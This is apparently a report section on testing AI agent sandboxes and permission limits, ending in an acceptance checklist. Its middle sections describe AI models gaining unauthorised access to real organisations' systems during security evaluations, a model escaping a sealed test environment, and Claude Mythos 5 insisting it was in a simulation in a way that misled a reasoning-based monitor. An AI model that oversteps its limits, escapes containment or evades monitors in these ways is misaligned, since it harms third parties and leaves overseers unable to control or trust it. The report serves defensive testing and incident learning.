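Scripted tests find only the failures that somebody thought of. A test that checked whether blocked domains were unreachable would have passed in the Cowork leak, which went through an approved domain. In the UK AI Security Institute's benchmark, frontier models often escaped misconfigured containers. The shop should also ask someone who didn't write the rules to look for ways around them.

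### Limits that fail silently

Most software faults lead to complaints, but when a limit on an agent's tools stops working, there may be fewer complaints because calls that used to fail now succeed. Routinely attempting a forbidden call is one of the few ways to notice this silent failure.

Companies that use GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, can write a policy file that sets rules for all their developers, such as which plugins they may install and whether they may skip approval prompts. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a validator for these files because malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced", according to the notice quoted in Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* An administrator could make a typing error and still believe that the rules applied.

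The validator can find such an error, but a valid file may still contain the wrong rules or fail to reach a developer's computer. Convective, a consultancy, recommends opening a new session after each change and checking which rules it has loaded. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot fetches the file when a user signs in, keeps it in memory and refreshes it hourly. A test in a session that was already open may therefore check the old rules.

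The rules also may not cover every place an agent runs. When GitHub (2026) extended the file to its desktop app and cloud agent in July, it warned that any client outside the policy is a gap. Convective points out that the desktop app's local sandbox, released in September, doesn't apply to cloud sessions or remote hosts.

A sandbox may also never start. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two other programs, bubblewrap and socat. If either is missing, or the system is unsupported (such as Windows without its Linux environment), Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. Engineers call this failing open. The agent still works, so the developer may not notice. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes Claude Code exit at start-up instead, which is called failing closed. Some developers will then be unable to work until they install the missing program.

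That setting covers only start-up. By default, Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. If the developer has a standing rule that allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns off these retries.

When smaller features fail, they can either protect a secret or expose it. Claude Code's proxy can swap a placeholder for the real secret, as Docker's does. If it can't decrypt a request, the website receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the secret isn't exposed. An administrator can also hide only the parts of a file that match a pattern. If nothing matches, Claude Code on Linux leaves the whole file readable by default. That default suits files that may not contain the secret, but Anthropic recommends blocking the file when the pattern might miss one that is there. A test that tries to read the secret would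 reveal a bad pattern in seconds.

### Settings that ran before the user had agreed

A limit that works later can fail at start-up if events happen in the wrong order. Flaws in Claude Code, for example, let code run before the developer had agreed to trust a project. Anthropic explains that, in the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings file, which can name commands to run automatically, before it showed the trust prompt. The prompt appeared as designed, but the commands could already have run by then.

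The other cases had the same general cause, and the repair in each was to hold back the project's settings until the developer agreed.

Tests of the sandbox or the permission prompts would have missed these flaws if they began after the user was asked whether to trust the project. To check for them, a tester can open a practice project whose settings would create a harmless marker file, decline to trust the project, and confirm that the file doesn't exist. Accepting trust in a second run should create the file, which shows that the test can detect the problem.

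### Security tests that reached real systems

The most serious cases of untested limits in 2026 occurred in evaluations of the models themselves. Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a fictional target in an isolated environment, usually with the product's normal safeguards switched off. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of such tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

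Irregular, an outside company that builds these tests, had supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but neither company knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. One attempt to contact an outside server from each environment could have revealed the open connection before any model ran. The precautions Anthropic says it missed include checking every internet path beforehand, watching the logs live and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the incidents either.

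The first review, which relied on an AI agent to search the records, was also incomplete: it missed another set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator it had engaged to investigate. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, so at least one environment had been open to the internet for about six months before anyone noticed. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

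Meta and Google had similar incidents. In August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had then broken into an outside service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test run by Irregular (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Irregular said both cases involved the problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

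These cases therefore look more like one fault at a shared supplier than three separate lapses. If Meta or Google had tested only its own sandboxes, it would not have found the fault. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Without full agreement, each side can easily assume that the other has checked the network.

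Checking the network settings would not have prevented every incident that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had left a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. To find flaws like that, people or models have to actively try to get out of the environment.

### Why the model's account is weak evidence

Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company considered the behaviour misaligned and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

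Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three original incidents. Its new live monitors caught this behaviour reliably, and the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A firewall log would have recorded the outside connections regardless of the model's reasoning.

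Better models reduce this risk without removing it. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this test.

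### What changed afterwards

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused the tests and added a classifier that checks for a model probing its environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It reviewed its own sandboxes and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandboxes.

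Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and the keys must be kept outside it. The tester must verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. The model should be told to stop and report if it succeeds. Every exercise must be solvable, because an agent that can't reach its intended target often looks for another way.

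Anthropic also now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording becomes false if the network is misconfigured, and may lead the model to treat real websites as fake, while the new wording remains a valid instruction.

Google said it had contacted the affected companies and worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's processes. Irregular said it had fixed all known issues, and it was preparing a white paper, according to Shepparton News.

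### What official guidance asks for

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced the six-agency guidance led by Australia on 1 May 2026, before most of these disclosures. The guidance already told organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, in the passage quoted by TinyFish. For the shop, this means testing recovery as well as prevention. Staff should have practised stopping the agent and reversing a wrong refund.

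The US standards agency NIST has a narrower project on agent identity and authorization. In a February 2026 concept paper, its cybersecurity centre proposed extending existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents, according to Claw Times. Each agent would have an identity separate from any person's, which the organisation would manage from creation to removal. NIST was adapting its catalogue of security controls for single agents and groups of agents, but as of April it had not announced a publication date. An operator can already test the basic idea by withdrawing an agent's token and confirming that the server refuses the agent's next call while the employee's login still works.

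The six agencies focus on how much damage an agent could do, while the identity project focuses on establishing which agent acted and with what permission. An organisation could meet one of these aims and still fail the other. It could identify every agent reliably but give some far too much access, or it could confine its agents tightly but let several share a login, leaving investigators unable to tell them apart.

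NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, gives more attention to testing. It defines "super intelligence agents" as generative models with software that gives them tools, which includes ordinary agents. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called the document the US government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes used in model tests.

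The ten practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but several would suit the shop. They include:

- designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations
- testing those controls with people and AI systems before relying on them
- validating the monitors as well as the limits
- verifying and strengthening containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

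The agencies would use AI systems as attackers only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, a sensible condition after a year in which tests themselves caused harm.

The agencies define a "control incident" as significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. This could mislead a company that copies the definition into its own procedures, because it excludes harm from prompt injection, where the attacker supplies the instruction. The shop should record both kinds of incident, since a forged delivery note and a model's own mistake may reveal the same missing limit.

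### An acceptance checklist

Before the agent handles real orders, the shop should have the evidence listed in the right-hand column, with a date and the name of the person responsible for each item. After any update to the agent, its rules or a supplier's systems, the shop should repeat the tests that the update could affect.

| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every rule allows what it should and refuses what it should | Results of the paired tests, with matching entries from the database and payment processor |
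| The approved rules are the ones in force | The rules loaded in a new session, compared with the approved file |
| The agent won't run without its sandbox | The start-up error from a test machine with a required component removed |
| Nothing leaves except by approved routes | The log of the shop's test server, showing no contact from the sandbox |
| An untrusted project can't run commands | No marker file after a tester opened the practice project and declined to trust it |
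| The limits cover every place the agent runs | A list of computers, cloud services and suppliers, with a test result for each |
| The shop can withdraw the agent's access | The server's refusal of a call made with a revoked token |
| Somebody responds to a breach | The alert from a staged attempt, and the time at which a person stopped the agent |
| Staff can repair a mistake | Records of a reversed test refund and a database restored from backup |
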